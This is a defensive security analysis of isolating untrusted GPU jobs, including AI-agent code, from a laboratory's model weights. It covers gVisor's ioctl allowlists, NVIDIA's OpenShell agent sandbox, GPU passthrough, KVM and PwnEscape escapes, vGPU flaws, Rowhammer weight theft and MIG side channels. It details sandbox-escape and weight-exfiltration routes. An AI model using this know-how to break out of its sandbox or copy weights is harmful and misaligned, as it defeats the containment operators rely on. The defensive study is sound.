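gVisor has a similar proxy, tpuproxy, for Google's AI chips, which are called TPUs. It also forwards ioctl calls from an allowlist, and gVisor's developers attach the same warnings about driver flaws and direct memory access. They give a general reason: gVisor imitates the Linux kernel, which itself has limited control over how external devices isolate memory and schedule work.

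The main difference is in the device files. For version 4 chips and older, tpuproxy exposes numbered `/dev/accel` files. For version 5 and later, it exposes files from VFIO, the Linux framework that hypervisors use to assign a device to a virtual machine. VFIO lets an ordinary program operate a device without a large device-specific driver in the kernel. A malicious TPU job may therefore have less privileged code to attack than a malicious CUDA job, although gVisor's developers don't make that claim.

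VFIO could also use the IOMMU to isolate the chip's memory access, but gVisor doesn't configure this. Its developers write that the user's application would have to set it up, so an operator can't rely on this isolation if the application is malicious.

### Which commands belong on the list?

gVisor's developers built nvproxy's list by running many CUDA programs in the sandbox, and they expected it to keep changing as people used nvproxy for more purposes. Two changes that contributors proposed in April 2026 show pressure in both directions.

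Proposal 12921 would make nvproxy refuse commands whose parameters it forwards without knowing what the fields contain. This would shrink the part of the driver that a job can reach, but it could break programs that use those commands. Proposal 12945 would allow commands for GPU profiling tools, which developers use to find out why a program is slow. It would tie those commands to a new driver capability, so an operator could perhaps enable profiling only for trusted researchers.

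Google made that kind of separation on Android phones, where attackers already target GPU drivers. According to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025), most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have gone after the GPU. Google worked with the chip designer Arm on the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are in about 45% of Android devices. They sorted its ioctl commands into three groups:

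- Ordinary apps can still use the commands they need for normal operation.
- Only debugging tools, and apps that their developers have marked as debuggable, can use profiling commands.
- Production apps can't use commands that are obsolete or meant only for developing the driver.

Google introduced the restrictions gradually to avoid breaking apps. It first applied them to selected system apps and logged forbidden calls without blocking them. Once it judged from the logs that the rules were probably safe, it applied them to all apps by default and let developers request exceptions. The Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* lists Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones as using the filter.

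gVisor's developers could use the same method to tighten nvproxy's list, since logging calls before refusing them would show which programs a change would break. They could not simply copy Android's filter, though. It works on ioctl numbers, which is enough when profiling commands have numbers of their own. NVIDIA's driver puts many unrelated commands behind one number, so a useful filter has to read the parameters, as nvproxy does.

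### What OpenShell's controls can inspect

NVIDIA makes a stronger claim than Google or gVisor's developers. In NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026), the company writes that in OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents, "enabling GPU access does not relax any security control". The option that adds a GPU only allocates hardware, while a separate policy file sets the controls. NVIDIA lists four that remain active:

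- Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a process can reach
- a network proxy that refuses connections by default
- a seccomp filter
- an unprivileged user account for the agent

The claim may well be true of these controls, but they don't cover the risk the GPU adds. When an OpenShell sandbox is a container, the agent's code can send requests to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. Landlock and the network proxy don't examine those requests. Running the code under an unprivileged account doesn't block them, because the driver accepts requests from ordinary users.

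NVIDIA writes that the remaining control, the seccomp filter, blocks system calls used for "direct hardware access", but the filter must allow CUDA's ioctl calls for the GPU to work. At best it could restrict which ioctl numbers those calls use. None of the four controls can refuse a particular second-layer command, so on this point OpenShell's containers protect the driver less than gVisor does.

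NVIDIA (2026) also argues that Landlock's rules still apply to an agent that escapes from its container's namespaces, which is true if the escape leaves the host's kernel intact. That kernel enforces Landlock, so an attacker who used a driver flaw to take it over could switch the rules off.

OpenShell's own code has also had serious flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 NVIDIA published fixes for 18 flaws in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw. Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10.

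One of the two, CVE-2026-65093, let an attacker escape the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as affected and classifies the flaw as an uncontrolled search path, meaning a program looks for files or code in places an attacker may control. The 2025 flaw in the Container Toolkit's hook was similar, because an image could make a privileged program load the wrong library.

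The other, CVE-2026-65083, was in the programming interface that sets up sandboxes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes the cause as "an incomplete list of disallowed inputs". This is a common weakness of blocklists, which permit anything they don't list. When an allowlist is missing an entry, by contrast, something stops working and people notice.

Security NEXT also describes a less severe flaw that let an attacker bypass some of OpenShell's network rules on Linux. These flaws show that an attacker may not need to attack the GPU driver if the software that applies the controls has bugs. None of the descriptions mentions the GPU, so they aren't evidence that GPU access weakened OpenShell.

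### Has anyone counted the flaws that an allowlist would block?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the known flaws in NVIDIA's driver that an allowlist would have stopped. gVisor's developers couldn't estimate the number in 2023 because NVIDIA disclosed so little about each flaw. Google argues that restricting commands protects users even from undiscovered flaws, which is true when exploiting the flaw requires a blocked command. But Google doesn't report how many known Mali flaws its filter would have stopped.

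NVIDIA's bulletins sometimes give enough detail to guess whether nvproxy would have blocked an exploit, as with the October 2025 flaw in the video decoder. But another flaw in that batch involved allocating a memory resource whose class NVIDIA didn't identify, so it isn't clear whether nvproxy would have refused the request.

*BEACON* (2025) presents a tool that generates restrictions for containers by observing what they do when they run. Its developers tested the restrictions against known flaws in the Linux kernel in general and counted how many of 71 containers each policy protected. They had to collect and interpret descriptions of the attacks by hand.

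BEACON's policies blocked one flaw in all 71 containers. For two others, which attackers reach through ioctl calls, the policies protected at most five containers, and an older tool, Confine, protected none. Those flaws were not in GPU drivers, but the variation suggests that a figure for one batch of NVIDIA flaws might not hold for the next.

Someone could attempt a similar count for NVIDIA's driver by comparing the published source code before and after a security update, finding the changes that fixed flaws, working out which commands lead to the changed code, and looking those commands up in nvproxy's tables. Some fixes would be hard to identify because each update also contains many unrelated changes, and flaws in the closed GSP firmware would be even harder to identify.

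If an allowlist had blocked 90 of the 98 driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in September 2026, the laboratory would have had fewer urgent updates to install, but an attacker would still have had eight flaws to try.

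## Does a virtual machine with its own GPU solve the problem?

Passthrough contains the attack that gVisor can't stop, which exploits a driver command that every CUDA program needs. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so the attack compromises only the guest's kernel. The attacker needs a second flaw to reach the host, and researchers published at least five in 2026 that would have worked on some hosts.

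### How the host hands over a GPU

Suppose the laboratory gives its unreviewed job a virtual machine and one of the eight GPUs. On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, in the host's kernel, runs the guest with the help of the processor's virtualisation features. An ordinary host process, often a program called QEMU, sets up the guest's memory and imitates devices such as disks and network cards. QEMU doesn't imitate the GPU. It gets the real one through VFIO, in these steps:

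1. The operator turns on the IOMMU, and Linux sorts the machine's devices into groups that the hardware can isolate from one another.
2. The host's NVIDIA driver releases the GPU, and a small general-purpose VFIO driver takes its place. If the group contains other devices, the host's drivers must release those too.
3. QEMU asks VFIO to let the GPU reach the guest's memory. VFIO pins that memory and fills in the IOMMU's tables, so that each address the guest regards as physical leads to the right page on the host.
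4. QEMU presents the GPU to the guest and maps the GPU's registers and memory into it. The guest can then use most of them without involving the host, though VFIO still controls a few settings.
5. The guest's kernel starts, finds the GPU and loads NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, which starts the firmware on the GSP.
6. When the virtual machine shuts down, VFIO resets the GPU, and the host can assign it again.

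The small program that doubled a million numbers runs in the guest as it would anywhere else. When the GPU fetches the numbers from main memory, it uses the guest's addresses and the IOMMU translates them. If an attacker makes the driver give the GPU an address outside the guest's memory, the IOMMU has no entry for it and blocks the transfer.

In a virtual machine with its own GPU, each of the four imagined bugs that distinguished gVisor from a plain container would give the attacker only the guest's kernel. The Container Toolkit flaws would also have exposed only the guest, provided the toolkit ran there. Lin and colleagues' attack through corrupted driver data would probably be limited to the guest too, because that data would be in the guest's memory.

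Giving a virtual machine its own GPU, known as passthrough, leaves the GPU more exposed than an ordinary container does. In a container, the kernel-mode driver keeps a job away from most of the GPU's control registers. With passthrough, an attacker who has taken over the guest's kernel can use nearly all of them and send requests directly to the firmware.

### Where the boundary lies on a rented machine

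Many operators already have this protection without having set it up. Most of the GPU machines that Google Cloud rents out are virtual machines with whole GPUs assigned through passthrough. Google Cloud's sandboxing guide says the sandbox is meant to protect the kernel of the "underlying Compute Engine instance", which is one of these rented machines. A job that breaks out of gVisor through the NVIDIA driver would therefore take over the customer's rented machine, but not Google's physical one.

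This protects Google and its other customers, but not weights that the customer keeps on the same rented machine. A laboratory that rents its GPUs can get the benefit of passthrough by running untrusted jobs on one rented machine and serving its model on another.

Some rented machines have only part of a GPU. Google Cloud's list of GPUs for its sandbox excludes machine types with less than one RTX PRO 6000. Dividing a GPU among virtual machines requires more software on the host, so a customer who rents part of a GPU can't assume the same isolation as with a whole one.

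### Flaws in KVM

Wilhelm (2021), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, described an escape through a bug in KVM itself. As far as he knew, earlier public accounts of KVM escapes had all relied on bugs in helper programs such as QEMU. The KVM bug had been exploitable for only about five months before its discovery, so he expected it to affect few real systems.

Researchers published four more KVM escapes in 2026. Three of them require nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Kim (2026) reported in *Januscape* a use-after-free bug in the code KVM uses to manage memory for such guests. The bug had been in Linux for 16 years, according to *Januscape Linux flaw*, a University of Michigan notice to its system administrators. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that Kim had since found another escape, Zapscape, in the same part of KVM.

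The third flaw, CVE-2026-99312, let researchers at the security firm Terra Security read about 127 GB of a host's memory from inside a virtual machine they had rented from DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). KVM had kept a pointer to a memory page that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused the page, the guest could fill it with false address translations, which the processor followed to any page on the host. On their own server, the researchers also changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. A 2022 patch for a different security flaw had introduced the bug.

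The remaining escape, ITScape, affects hosts with Arm processors, and VPNCentral's *PoC Released for ITScape Linux Kernel KVM Escape Vulnerability* reports that a working exploit is public. This matters for GPU jobs because some of NVIDIA's newest machines, including those based on the GB200, use Arm processors.

| Flaw | Vulnerable hosts | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
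| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Intel and AMD, with nested virtualisation | Administrator rights in the guest | Code running on the host |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | Intel and AMD, with nested virtualisation | Control of the guest's kernel | Code running on the host |
| CVE-2026-99312 | AMD, with nested virtualisation | Administrator rights in the guest | Reading and writing the host's memory |
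| ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) | Arm | Control of a guest | Code running on the host |

A machine-learning job seldom needs to run virtual machines of its own. If the laboratory's machine has Intel or AMD processors, turning off nested virtualisation would block all three flaws that depend on it. Many of the cloud providers that Terra's researchers surveyed avoided CVE-2026-99312 because they had never enabled the feature on AMD hosts.

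The laboratory could also run the job as an ordinary user inside the guest, without the administrator rights that these attacks need. But an attacker could gain those rights by using a flaw in the guest's NVIDIA driver to take over the guest's kernel, and then take over the host through KVM. The guest's driver therefore still needs prompt updates, even though a flaw in it no longer exposes the host directly.

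Severity scores are a poor guide to which KVM flaws are urgent. The Linux kernel's security team scored CVE-2026-99312 at 8.8, while Red Hat, expecting nothing worse than a crash, gave it a preliminary score of 5.6. There are no reports of attackers using that flaw, though NHN Cloud hasn't explained how malware got onto its hypervisors.

### PwnEscape

In August 2026, Vercel, which runs its customers' code in small virtual machines, offered $1 million in prizes to researchers who could break its sandbox. *PwnEscape* describes how Yibelo's team at the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in the host's ordinary Linux networking code. The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, allowed an attack to bypass KVM entirely.

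When a guest sends a network packet, the host sometimes fills in a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. The guest specifies where in the packet the checksum goes. The host checked the packet's header before writing the checksum, so a malicious guest could make it overwrite part of the header after the check. The host then handled the packet using values it had not checked.

The team's attack on Vercel's live service showed only that a guest could read the host's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), each packet could leak about 32 bytes, and a guest could send any number of packets. On the team's own machines, two packets were enough to crash a host, and a longer attack gave the guest administrator control of it. Vercel found no sign that anyone in the challenge had read a customer's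 data.

An attacker would need 2.5 billion packets to copy 80 GB of weights at 32 bytes a packet, even if every packet returned a useful part of them. An access key might fit in one or two packets, so the memory leak would probably be most useful to someone stealing model weights as a source of credentials. Full control of the host would be far more dangerous than the leak.

The attacker must already be running code in a guest. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) describes the affected systems as KVM guests that connect to the host's network through virtio-net, a common type of virtual network card. Yibelo writes that the escape also worked with many other hypervisors.

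No public test appears to have used a guest with a GPU, but nothing about the flaw suggests that a GPU would make a difference. Passthrough changes how a guest reaches its GPU but doesn't change its network card, so a GPU guest with a virtio-net card on an unpatched Linux host should be as exposed as Vercel's sandboxes were. The laboratory could avoid the problem by giving the untrusted guest no network card, which would also make it harder to send stolen weights out. Assigning a physical network card to the guest would probably avoid the flawed code too, but the host would then have another physical device to confine.

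The Linux developers' fix adds a check at five places in the networking code, and its author calls it "a defence in depth measure". Similar mistakes may therefore remain. Yibelo's team found the underlying flaw in only three days, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the source code analysis, so other teams may soon find more flaws.

A guest also depends on other host software that handles its requests. Google Cloud warns that storage drivers run outside its sandbox and may have privileged access to the machine, so a flaw in one could compromise the kernel that the sandbox is meant to protect. Jobs in Google Cloud's lightweight virtual machines can reach information about the customer's cluster over the network unless the customer blocks that access.

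### VFIO and traffic between devices

VFIO exposes much less code to an attacker than NVIDIA's driver does, but it has had flaws. CVE-2020-12888 let a guest crash some hosts by using a device's memory after turning off access to it. There seems to be no public case of a guest taking control of a host through VFIO.

Configuration mistakes may be a bigger risk. VFIO doesn't allow a GPU to be assigned to a virtual machine while a host driver is using another device in the same IOMMU group, which stops operators from splitting a group by accident. Some operators bypass this check with an unofficial kernel patch that makes Linux treat the devices as separate groups. The patch changes only Linux's records, so the devices can still send each other data that doesn't pass through the IOMMU.

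The same problem arises when operators turn off Access Control Services in the PCIe switches to speed up communication between GPUs. (PCIe is the standard connection between a computer's processor and its devices.) Linux sets its groups when it discovers the devices, so it may still treat two GPUs as isolated after a script has turned the feature off. A guest that controls one GPU might then be able to read or write another GPU's memory behind the same switch. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on GPU guests, but a laboratory that moves a machine from training to sandboxing should first restore the original settings and restart the machine.

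Even a correct configuration leaves some shared hardware, such as the memory controller behind Song and colleagues' timing attack.

### Could an attacker leave something in the GPU?

When the laboratory loads its weights on Tuesday onto the GPU that Monday's untrusted job used, their safety depends on the reset in between. (Whether a reset also clears old data from the GPU's memory is a question about sharing GPUs.)

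A reset returns the GPU's circuits to their starting state. The GSP's main firmware should not carry over, because the driver loads a new copy each time it starts the GPU. That copy comes from the new guest's own files, which an attacker in the previous guest couldn't change.

The card also has a flash memory chip that holds the firmware the GPU needs to start up. This chip keeps its contents through resets and power cuts. NVIDIA's recent GPUs check a digital signature before they run this firmware, so an attacker would need a flaw in that check or in the signed firmware. A guest with passthrough is well placed to look for such a flaw because it can use the GPU's registers directly.

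No public report seems to describe malicious code that survived a reset on one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin included firmware flaws, but a flaw in running firmware doesn't by itself let an attacker alter the flash chip, and the public record doesn't show whether any of those flaws could. The laboratory could compare the chip's contents with a known good copy between jobs, but if it reads the chip through the GPU, compromised firmware might return false contents.

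### NVLink and its switches

In a typical eight-GPU server, the GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, a fast NVIDIA connection with its own switch chips. This traffic doesn't pass through the IOMMU, so something else has to isolate one guest's GPUs from another's.

NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software does this by configuring the switches. An operator can assign all eight GPUs and the switches to a single guest, which leaves no other guest to protect. Alternatively, the operator can run Fabric Manager in a small, separate virtual machine that controls the switches and divides the GPUs into sets. Before a guest starts, Fabric Manager enables the links within that guest's set and keeps its links to other GPUs disabled. A guest with one GPU gets no NVLink connections, which suits the laboratory's untrusted job.

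Isolation therefore also depends on Fabric Manager and the switches. If Fabric Manager enabled the wrong links, one guest's GPU might reach another guest's GPU memory, and neither the hypervisor nor the IOMMU would detect it.

No published attack appears to have crossed between guests over NVLink. The nearest evidence concerns NVOS, the operating system for some of NVIDIA's network switches. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's own staff found a high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-24185, in the settings of NVOS's remote login server. NVIDIA uses NVOS on the separate NVLink switches in its rack-sized systems, but not on the switch chips inside an eight-GPU server. An attacker would presumably also need network access to the switch's login server, which a well-run data centre would prevent.

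### Why vGPU is different

NVIDIA's vGPU software can divide a GPU among several guests, which passthrough can't. It gives each guest what looks like its own GPU, with a share of the memory. Each guest still loads an NVIDIA driver, but a component on the host called the Virtual GPU Manager divides up the real GPU. The guests' drivers send it requests to set up memory and channels, much as a containerised job sends requests to the host's driver.

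An attacker who takes over a guest can attack NVIDIA's vGPU manager on the host. The critical flaw in the September 2026 batch, CVE-2026-47574, was in this manager on Linux. HardverFokusz.hu doesn't explain how an attack would work, but the flaw's CVSS score is 9.9. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component's own domain can't score above 9.8. If NVIDIA used that version, it judged that an attacker could do harm beyond that domain, which for a vGPU manager would most likely mean crossing between a guest and the host or another guest.

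HardverFokusz.hu counts 76 high-severity and 37 medium-severity flaws in the batch. Subtracting Security NEXT's figures for the display driver leaves 13 high-severity and two medium-severity flaws in the vGPU software, besides the critical one.

Earlier updates had fixed similar flaws:

- **August 2025.** A malicious guest could overflow a buffer in the manager and perhaps run code there, according to GCVE (2025).
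- **October 2025.** A malicious guest could make the manager use a pointer that nobody had set, with code execution again among the possible results (Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (October 2025)* (2025)).
- **May 2026.** Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists several flaws, including CVE-2026-24187.

CVE-2026-24187 was also the worst flaw in that month's driver update. It affected both the driver and the vGPU manager, which suggests that they share code. Moving a job from an ordinary container to a vGPU guest may therefore leave the host exposed to some of the same flaws.

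vGPU still protects more than a plain container does, because bugs in the rest of the Linux kernel give an attacker only the guest. In that respect, it resembles gVisor. Both keep most of the host's kernel away from the job but leave some of NVIDIA's privileged code within reach. For the laboratory's untrusted job, a whole GPU through passthrough is the safer choice.

### What passthrough costs

While a GPU is assigned to one guest, no other guest can use it. The laboratory's machine could run at most eight GPU guests at a time, however small their jobs. If a job needs 8 GB of memory on an H100 with 80 GB, the other 72 GB goes unused until the guest shuts down.

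Passthrough also ties up main memory. A hypervisor can usually wait until a guest uses a page before allocating physical memory for it. With passthrough, VFIO normally pins all of the guest's memory at the start, because the GPU might access any page without warning. A guest with 256 GB takes 256 GB from the host even if its job uses only 20 GB, and eight such guests would need 2 TB.

Pinning also slows start-up. A 256 GB guest has about 67 million pages at the usual 4 KB size, and VFIO must pin each one and enter it in the IOMMU's tables. Using 2 MB pages reduces that to about 131,000. The guest then has to start its kernel, load the NVIDIA driver and initialise the GPU. Google Cloud's figure of one to two seconds for a lightweight virtual machine includes none of this GPU work.

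How much a virtual machine's startup time matters depends on the length of the job. If a guest took 30 seconds to start, startup would account for about 0.1% of the total time for a six-hour training run, but three-quarters of the total for a ten-second test of code written by an AI agent. An operator could keep guests running and reuse them, but then one job could leave something behind for the next.

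Calculations on the GPU should run at nearly full speed, since the guest submits work directly to the hardware. Communication between GPUs over PCIe can slow down more, because safe passthrough requires Access Control Services to stay on. NVLink avoids this slowdown, and on an H100 it carries up to 900 GB per second, about seven times as much as PCIe. A guest with several GPUs therefore depends on Fabric Manager for both speed and isolation. If a job spans several machines, each guest also needs direct access to a fast network card, which is one more physical device to assign and confine.

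### Lightweight virtual machines

Google Cloud builds its lightweight virtual machines with Cloud Hypervisor and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Both projects can attach a GPU through VFIO, so the lack of GPU support is a limit of Google's service, not of the technique.

The reason may be that Google's lightweight machines run inside a rented virtual machine. Google would have to pass the GPU through twice, and the rented machine would need its own IOMMU to confine the GPU to the lightweight machine. This arrangement also needs nested virtualisation, the feature behind three of the 2026 KVM flaws. But a malicious job in the lightweight machine would have to take over the rented machine's kernel before it could use those flaws against Google's host, because the attacks start from that kernel.

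An operator with physical machines doesn't need the extra layer and can attach a GPU directly to a small guest, for example with Docker or NVIDIA's OpenShell. But the guest must still pin its memory and load the full NVIDIA driver, so it loses much of the quick start and low overhead that make lightweight virtual machines attractive.

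## Can jobs share or reuse a GPU without reaching each other's data?

A guest that needs 8 GB wastes most of an 80 GB GPU if it has the GPU to itself, so operators have good reason to put several jobs on one GPU. Operators who do give each job a whole GPU usually assign that GPU to another job afterwards. Either way, the laboratory's weights may sit in the same memory chips that the unreviewed code uses or will use later.

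NVIDIA's GPUs normally stop one job from reading another's memory. But in 2026, researchers defeated that protection on workstation cards and copied a model's weights in minutes. Published attacks on data-centre GPUs have revealed much less, such as which model another job is running.

### Three ways to share a GPU

Every CUDA program runs in a GPU context, which resembles a CPU process and has its own page tables. By default, contexts share the GPU by time-slicing. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hardware scheduler gives each context a turn. Data from waiting jobs can stay in GPU memory, so the page tables have to keep the running job from accessing it.

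NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs work from several programs at the same time, which helps when no single program can keep the GPU busy. On recent GPUs each program still has its own page tables, but a serious error in one program can stop the others. MPS therefore suits programs whose owners trust one another.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself into up to four or seven partitions, depending on the GPU model. Each partition gets its own compute units, part of the shared L2 cache (fast memory between the compute units and the memory chips), and its own memory controllers and channels. NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 and released a second generation with the H100 in 2022.

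| Method | When jobs run | What separates their data | What they still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | In turns | Page tables | Compute units, L2 cache, memory chips |
| MPS | Together | Page tables | L2 cache, memory chips |
| MIG | Together | Page tables and separate memory hardware | The connection to the host, and some control hardware |

Jobs in containers share the host's driver however the operator shares or reuses the GPU, and an attacker who takes over that driver can read memory in every MIG partition.

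### What one job leaves for the next

When a program ends, the driver frees its GPU memory for other programs. Unless something erases the old data first, the next program might read it. Researchers recovered web pages from leftover GPU memory as early as 2014.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found a newer example, *LeftoverLocals*. Some GPUs did not clear their local memory (a small, fast store inside the compute units) between programs, so an attacker's program could read what the previous one had left there. On one AMD card, this flaw leaked about 181 MB for each question put to a language model, enough to reconstruct the model's answers accurately.

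The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not observe it on NVIDIA's. Apple fixed it in its M3 and A17 chips but left some older devices exposed. Qualcomm patched some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver. AMD announced a mode that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running side by side, but an administrator has to turn it on.

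Lin and colleagues observed in GPUBreach that NVIDIA's software filled freed regions of main GPU memory with zeros on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. That should protect the weights when the laboratory's model server shuts down normally and another container starts on the same GPU.

Passthrough makes it less certain that the GPU's memory is cleared between jobs, because each guest runs its own driver. If an untrusted job takes over its guest's kernel, it can skip the clearing step and read whatever data is already in the GPU's memory. A reset may not erase that data, because memory chips can keep their contents while they have power. The laboratory could start a small trusted guest between jobs to overwrite all the GPU's memory.

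The order of the jobs matters too. If an untrusted job runs on Monday and the weights are loaded on Tuesday, leftover data from Monday reveals nothing about the weights. But an untrusted job that runs on the same GPU on Wednesday could read what the weights left behind.

Clearing memory doesn't necessarily remove every trace of a job. *PAGE404* examined the GH200, which joins an Arm processor and a GPU in one module. Its GPU counts how often programs use particular regions of main memory. These counts remain after a program ends and reset only when a new program starts on an otherwise idle GPU. An attacker might use them to estimate how often another job had used a region, to within about 5%, though the counts contain none of the job's data.

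### Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, nearby rows can lose charge until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data without write permission or a software bug. Modern memory chips are designed to detect the pattern and refresh the threatened rows, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

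GPU page tables are an attractive target because they are stored in the same memory chips as the jobs' data. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in one of the attacking program's own page tables. With further preparation, this gave the program control over its address translations, so it could read and write anywhere in GPU memory, including memory belonging to other users' jobs.

The attacker needed no privileges beyond running ordinary CUDA programs on the card, an RTX A6000. Error correction had to be off, and the attack needed unified memory, which is usually available. It worked under both time-slicing and MPS. The researchers tested six sections of the card's memory and found 34 bits that flipped, nine of them useful for the attack. Finding each useful bit took about three hours on average, after which the program could take control in less than 20 seconds.

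They demonstrated three uses of this control over GPU memory:

- **Stealing weights.** They copied about 16 GB of weights from a running language-model server in roughly a minute and a half.
- **Stealing keys.** They recovered a private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond each time.
- **Sabotage.** They changed a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematics libraries, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%.

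The researchers used the copied weights to identify the model's family and did not rebuild a working model. But obtaining all the weights is the hard part of rebuilding a model, especially if it uses a known architecture.

Even with the IOMMU on, GPUBreach also reached the host's processor through driver data that the GPU could alter. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver's code used such data without checking it, and exploiting one was enough to take over the host.

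This last step may work on other GPUs if an attacker can first gain the same control over their memory. The researchers tested it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4, a data-centre card, by simulating the bit flips they couldn't produce there. It also worked on driver versions ranging from the 545 to the 580 series.

### Does error correction stop it?

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that help detect and repair errors. On the A6000, it can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three or more can look like a single flipped bit. The hardware may then flip the wrong bit and continue with corrupted data.

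NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer, and it was enough to stop the early attacks, which flipped few bits. However, ECC reduces the memory available to programs by about 6% and can slow them by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with ECC off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that ECC isn't enough on the A6000. Its new access patterns flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 45 in *GPUBreach*. With so many errors, two or three sometimes fell in the same block.

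They turned ECC on and ran the attack on four sections of the card's memory. It caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that it wrongly treated as repaired. Both kinds could give an attacker control of the host:

| Kind of error | What happened on the GPU | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|
| Three flipped bits, wrongly repaired | The attacking program kept running | Yes, even with the IOMMU on |
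| Two flipped bits, detected | The attacking program ran for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped it | Yes, with the IOMMU off |

The IOMMU was still useful against the more common kind of error, because the attacker had too little time to get past it. ECC also slowed the attack. Preparation alone took about four days with ECC on, while the whole attack took just over a minute with it off.

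Memory errors can cause harm even when they are detected. On the A6000, each detected error stops every program on the GPU until a reset, and the researchers caused about one an hour. The GPU replaces faulty rows with spare ones, but an attacker can use up the spares in a section of memory. Later faults in that section then remain even after the host restarts, so one tenant could leave the next with a damaged card.

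Operators can watch for sudden rises in corrected errors or replaced rows. This may catch a careless attacker, but an error that the hardware wrongly treats as repaired doesn't trigger a row replacement, and the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Workstation cards and data-centre GPUs

*GPUThor* produced bit flips on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, which are workstation cards. It produced none on newer Ada-generation workstation cards or on the data-centre cards tested, the A10, L4, L40 and A30. The A30 uses high-bandwidth memory, the same general type as the A100 and H100, while the other three data-centre cards use types closer to the A6000's.

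These results are reassuring for a laboratory with H100s, but they don't show that its GPUs are immune. An attack pattern has to suit the particular memory chip and its defences, so one pattern's failure on a card is little evidence that another would fail too. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice on Rowhammer lists GPUs from its Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected. Workstation cards are also used in the cloud, and three of the four vulnerable models that the researchers tested were in rented cloud machines.

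MIG might limit a Rowhammer attack because its partitions use separate memory channels. An attacker shouldn't be able to disturb rows in a neighbour's partition directly. But GPUBreach corrupts the attacker's own page tables, which would be in the attacker's own partition. Nobody appears to have tested whether MIG's hardware would still confine the attacker to that partition once the page tables were corrupted.

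### What a neighbour can learn from timing

Most published attacks on data-centre GPUs use a side channel, an indirect source of information such as how long an operation takes, instead of reading another job's memory. When two jobs share hardware, one can slow the other down, and the pattern of delays reveals something about what the job causing them is doing.

When jobs share a GPU by time-slicing, variations in the length of the time slices can reveal what another program is doing. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026) used this side channel to recover information about neural networks, with an average F1 score of 94.4%, or 73.7% in noisy conditions. The F1 score measures how accurately the attack sorts patterns into categories, so the information presumably concerns a network's structure, not its weights.

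MPS has side channels too, and *Veiled Pathways*, a 2024 study, found four of them. One depends on changes in the memory's operating frequency, and the others on how busy the GPU's video encoder, video decoder and image decoder are. The study also showed that information can get past MIG through the GPU's connection to the host.

MIG blocks some older attacks. In a typical cache attack, the attacker fills part of a cache and watches for another job to push the data out. *Behind Bars* confirmed that this doesn't work across MIG partitions, because each has its own part of the L2 cache.

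But the researchers found another route through the cache on the H100 and H200. GPUs use commands called memory barriers to make memory operations happen in the right order. A barrier in one partition slows certain reads in the others by about 0.7% on average. Starting a GPU function triggers a barrier, so an attacker can detect when a neighbour starts a function.

Different language models start their functions in different patterns. The attack used these patterns to identify which of 20 models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of about 94%. For one model, it could also count the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) in an answer with 97.4% accuracy. This form of the attack fails on the older A100 and A30, because starting a function on them doesn't trigger the barrier.

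*PAGE404* broke MIG's isolation in a different way on the GH200. When the GPU often reads a region of main memory, the driver moves that region's data into GPU memory to save time. All MIG partitions share the counters behind this feature and the driver code that responds to them, so an attacker can watch for delays in moving its own data.

The researchers identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of about 94%. Performance fell to 72% accuracy when they trained the attack on one provider's machine and used it on another's. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6. They could even recognise programs that ran only on the CPU.

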